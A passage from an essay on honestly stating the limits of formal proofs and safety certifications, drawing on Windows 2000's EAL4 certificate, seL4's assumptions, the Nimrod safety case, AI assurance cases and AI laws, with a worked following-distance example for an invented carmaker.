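| Somebody may have forgotten a requirement | Show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, or else measure how much of the code the tests exercise |
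| The program may contain code that no requirement calls for | Look for it by review or analysis |

Brown and colleagues added that testing "will always remain mandatory" for the compiled program.

The last two rows cover a benefit of testing that a manager could easily miss. When engineers test a program, they also record which parts of the code the tests never reach, and an unreached part may reveal a missing requirement. A proof doesn't run the code, so it doesn't provide this clue. The old tests therefore gave protection beyond their stated purpose, much as the extra 34.9 m of following distance did, and the supplement requires manufacturers to replace that protection.

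Moy and Ledinot report that nobody had died because of wrongly implemented software requirements since the standard's earlier version appeared in 1992. That record comes almost entirely from software that engineers had tested in the usual way, so it provides little evidence about DO-333. They also write that the errors in software already in service tend to be in the requirements, which a proof takes as given.

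NASA's slides about SPIDER, a computer designed to survive electromagnetic interference, offer a short example of good disclosure. Three consecutive lines on one slide state that the formal proof guarantees recovery from normal disturbances, that laboratory tests confirmed the proof's assumptions, and that there is no mathematical guarantee of recovery from a "massive upset". A manager who read only that slide would know roughly what the proof covered.

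### The Windows 2000 certificate

Customers can rarely inspect the code of the software they buy. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security, an independent laboratory evaluates a product for them. The developer specifies the product's version and configuration, the threats it should resist, and the conditions its surroundings must meet, such as users not writing down their passwords. Under *CC:2022* (Common Criteria, 2022), evaluators treat these conditions as true and do not test them. Developers may not make such assumptions about the product itself.

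The result is a conditional statement, like the conclusion of a safety proof. If the product and its surroundings each meet their requirements, there is assurance that together they counter the listed threats. The certificate also applies only to the listed version. A certificate for version 1.0 does not cover version 1.0.1, as CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains, although developers can apply to extend it.

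A certificate usually carries an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7, which indicates how thorough the evaluation was, not how hard the product is to attack. Windows 2000 received level 4 in 2002, and Microsoft's *Overview* called this "the highest level of evaluation yet achieved".

Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, objected that the level is meaningless until you know the requirements. Suppose you need a program that always paints the screen black. Somebody could build one that reliably paints it red and get it evaluated at level 4. *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* quotes the requirements for Windows 2000, which assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and attacks that were "inadvertent or casual". Shapiro translated this as advice not to connect the computer to the internet, use email on it, or install software from anyone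 you don't completely trust.

Shapiro overstated part of his case. He wrote that a level 4 evaluation need not examine the software at all, but evaluation at that level, officially described as "methodically designed, tested and reviewed", included looking at a sample of the code. The laboratory also evaluated features beyond the basic requirements, such as file encryption. Shapiro was also developing a rival operating system, which he expected to reach level 7. But his main point doesn't depend on any of this, because anyone could read the requirements and see that they left out determined attackers. He acknowledged that no better set of standard requirements for operating systems existed, and that commercial Unix-based systems did no better.

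Microsoft's overview named the set of requirements but didn't mention that they assumed friendly users. It did warn that certified products could still have vulnerabilities. A later Microsoft blog post, *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4*, presented EAL4 as a measure of how secure the products were.

Some evidence suggests that customers drew the wrong conclusion. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, part of an email discussion, Shapiro (2002) agreed with another specialist that businesses considered level 4 systems good enough for serious use, and said the businesses were wrong because attackers routinely broke into such systems. In another message, Shapiro blamed "grade inflation" among the people who ran the standard, who had described the risk in the intended setting as "moderate". These are experts' impressions and don't show that anybody used Windows more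 riskily because of its certificate, but they suggest that publishing a limit is not enough if it sits in a long document while people quote a single number.

### seL4's list of assumptions

The verified kernel seL4 has a separate page, *What the Proofs Assume*, that states the limits of its proofs. The page is a good model of how to qualify a guarantee.

It reports that on ARM processors, about 340 lines of low-level code and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel have no proof. It also identifies a weaker part of the argument. The proof depends on certain conditions about how the kernel uses memory, and readers have to trust the developers to have thought of all of them.

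The page states openly that one assumption is known to be false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which they could, but the model omits timing, and an attacker might learn something from how long an operation takes. The theorem is still valid, but only for the channels in the model.

Under another entry, customers who want the guarantee must verify the software that controls any device that can write directly to memory, because such a device could overwrite the kernel. A company that reads this can act on it before connecting a network card.

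The developers write that assumptions "are not limitations or problems", which is too generous. An unverified network card is a problem for someone who thinks the proof covers it. The page also doesn't explain how a machine's owner could find out that an assumption no longer holds. Still, a buyer who asked every vendor for a list this frank would learn a lot from which ones refused.

### The Nimrod safety case

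Even a perfect list of assumptions doesn't show that a system is safe enough for a particular job. Engineers make that argument in an assurance case, also called a safety case, which connects each safety claim to evidence for it. A proof can be part of that evidence.

On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel reached a very hot pipe on a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had declared it safe. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, describes a safety case that took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books).

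In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained how this could happen. The Ministry of Defence paid the aircraft's manufacturers to write the safety case. The engineers and crews who worked with the Nimrod every day had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. About 40 per cent of the risks it identified were never properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

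According to the review, the underlying problem was that everyone assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people writing the safety case were gathering evidence for a conclusion they had already reached, and Haddon-Cave called such cases self-fulfilling prophecies.

As quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the review also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. So the actual safety case did harm mainly by wasting the best chance to find the fault. The complacency already existed, though the safety case may have helped it last. A company that already believes its AI system is safe could use proofs in the same way, proving the properties it expects to hold without looking hard for others.

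Haddon-Cave also cites a civilian example from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but he recommended making them much shorter, writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases". John McDermid and Tim Kelly, specialists at the University of York, had similarly advised that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and not that "the system is safe". To show how risks are controlled, a writer has to identify at least some of them.

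### Assurance cases for AI

AI companies and governments have begun to use assurance cases too. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer templates and explain why traditional assurance cases don't fit AI. Aircraft engineers work from a specification and can list most of the ways a part might fail, whereas AI developers train a model first and then discover what it can do. AI developers also often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. And a company that builds a product on another company's model may not find out that the supplier has changed it.

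The last difference is the most serious for a proof, because a proof about a component doesn't cover its replacement. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the safety case after every change or test, and a registry that keeps approved versions. This would help with stale evidence, but it could also make the Nimrod's failure much easier to repeat if the software keeps producing long, tidy documents that nobody reads critically.

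*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) suggests measuring "invalidation latency", which is roughly how long people go on relying on a claim after something it depended on has changed. For the following-distance proof, this might be the time between a supplier changing the brake pads and the company withdrawing its guarantee. A registry of up-to-date documents would offer little assurance if the withdrawal took a year.

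How to present such guarantees to the public is still an open problem. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a report from a workshop of researchers in several fields, lists it among its questions for future research, along with how to certify AI systems for different kinds of guarantee.

### What AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from these models or how a developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. It doesn't mention formal proofs, but a developer that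 used a narrow proof to imply that its model couldn't cause such a disaster might break the law. A carmaker that exaggerated a proof about following distance would be subject to ordinary consumer law, as Tesla was.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. The version legislators passed in 2025, before amendments, prohibited knowingly false or materially misleading statements in the required documents. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. The audits' value will depend on whether the auditors examine the safety of the systems or, as at Ladbroke Grove, mostly the paperwork.

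The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving certified systems legal protection. Authorities presume that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements if it follows an official European standard, and that it meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate from a recognised European cybersecurity scheme. Both presumptions apply only to the requirements that the standard or certificate covers. The first European cybersecurity scheme is based on Common Criteria, so somebody will have to read the assumptions behind each certificate, as Shapiro did with Windows 2000.

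Despite these presumptions, authorities can still act against a system that complies with the Act but turns out to be dangerous. The Act doesn't treat a formal proof as a special category of evidence, but it does address complacency. Providers must disclose each high-risk system's limitations and design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

### Rewriting "our following-distance controller is proved safe"

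None of these laws prescribes wording for a narrow proof. Suppose a carmaker wants to describe honestly its proof for the controller from the safe-distance example. (The company and its procedures are invented.) It should start with the assumptions, because checking them may change everything else.

| Assumption | Evidence | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Brake tests on many kinds of vehicle | The car records any harder braking ahead and reports it to the company |
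| This car can brake at 5 m/s² or more | Tests with worn tyres and a full load | Rain and wheel-slip sensors warn the driver and lengthen the gap |
| The brakes respond within 0.5 s | Timing tests on the finished car | The car times every response |
| The car measures the gap and both speeds correctly | Comparison with surveying instruments | Radar and camera readings check each other |
| The compiled software behaves like the code in the proof | A check like the one aircraft makers carry out | The controller won't start with any other version |

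Asking the company for evidence would expose a problem in the first row, without anyone having to find a mistake in the proof. The assumed limit of 8 m/s² is too low, because many modern cars can stop from 100 km/h in under 40 m on a dry road, which requires an average deceleration of more than 9.6 m/s². The company should raise the limit to at least 10 m/s². At 10 m/s², the minimum gap at 108 km/h rises from 55.1 m to 66.4 m.

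The fourth row also matters more than it seems, because a car that overestimates the gap by just 2 m can hit the vehicle ahead at up to 16 km/h.

With the assumptions corrected, the rest of the statement might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Property | A car that starts with at least the calculated gap won't hit the vehicle it is following in its lane. At 108 km/h, the gap is 66.4 m. |
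| Operating domain | Dry, mapped motorways at up to 108 km/h, with approved tyres and the controller switched on |
| Exclusions | Wet or icy roads, vehicles that cut in, vehicles ahead that hit something and stop dead, collisions from behind, and human drivers who keep the same gap. Nobody has proved anything about other situations either. |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or immediately if the company changes the software, sensors, brakes or approved tyres, or finds that an assumption is false |
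| Safeguards that stay | The separate emergency brake, the camera that checks the driver's attention, wet-road testing of the whole car, and the existing 90 m cruising gap |
| Changes in use to track | Following gaps, speeds, hours of use, journeys on other roads, drivers' attention, and the company's own hours of testing outside the operating domain |

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a report on priorities for AI safety research, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). The proof verifies the property in the first row of the table. Whether that property is what passengers need is a validation question, and the exclusions are a good place to start. The table makes this question hard to avoid, as does Keles's proposal to name the property and drop the phrase "formally verified software".

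The last two rows address risk compensation. The company may not remove any of the listed safeguards because of the proof alone. It could shorten the 90 m gap later, after collecting separate evidence that the assumptions hold. It would need about 3,000 emergency stops with no broken assumption to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one stop in 1,000 breaks one. Collecting that evidence at the 90 m gap is safer, because some failures that are harmless there would cause a crash at 66.4 m.

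The company should track how people use the car because crashes would reveal a problem too slowly. A 9.4 per cent rise in crashes outside the operating domain would be enough to cancel the benefit of a proof that covers a tenth of the risk. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise, the company would need roughly 1,900 such crashes before the change and as many after it. But it could notice within weeks that drivers had started to speed or look at their phones.

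Few buyers will read two tables. The version for the public could be:

> On a dry motorway, this car keeps far enough back to stop without hitting the car in front, as long as both cars' brakes perform as expected. On a wet or icy road, or when another car cuts in, it may not stop in time, so watch the road and be ready to brake. We have not proved that the car is safe in any other way.

### Evidence and judgement behind the statement

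Experiments on differential privacy give some support for the plain language of the public version. The decision to tell readers what to do, as well as what might go wrong, rests on judgement. So does the final sentence, which is meant to stop readers from assuming that the list of exclusions is complete.

Aircraft makers and security laboratories have long used written assumptions and certificates that lapse when a product changes, which shows that these methods are workable. This experience doesn't show how many accidents the methods prevent, because nobody seems to have compared similar projects with and without them. Nobody seems to have tested whether the term "risk case" produces more critical thinking than "safety case" either. Monitors also need to be tested themselves, as Tesla's difficulties with detecting poor visibility suggest.

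The two rows about risk compensation have the least direct evidence. They rely on Hedlund's conditions for it and on the Ariane 5 case. Keeping a safeguard costs money, and if the proof's assumptions are sound, some of that money is wasted. A company should therefore state in advance what evidence would allow it to remove each safeguard, before a manager under pressure to cut costs has to decide.
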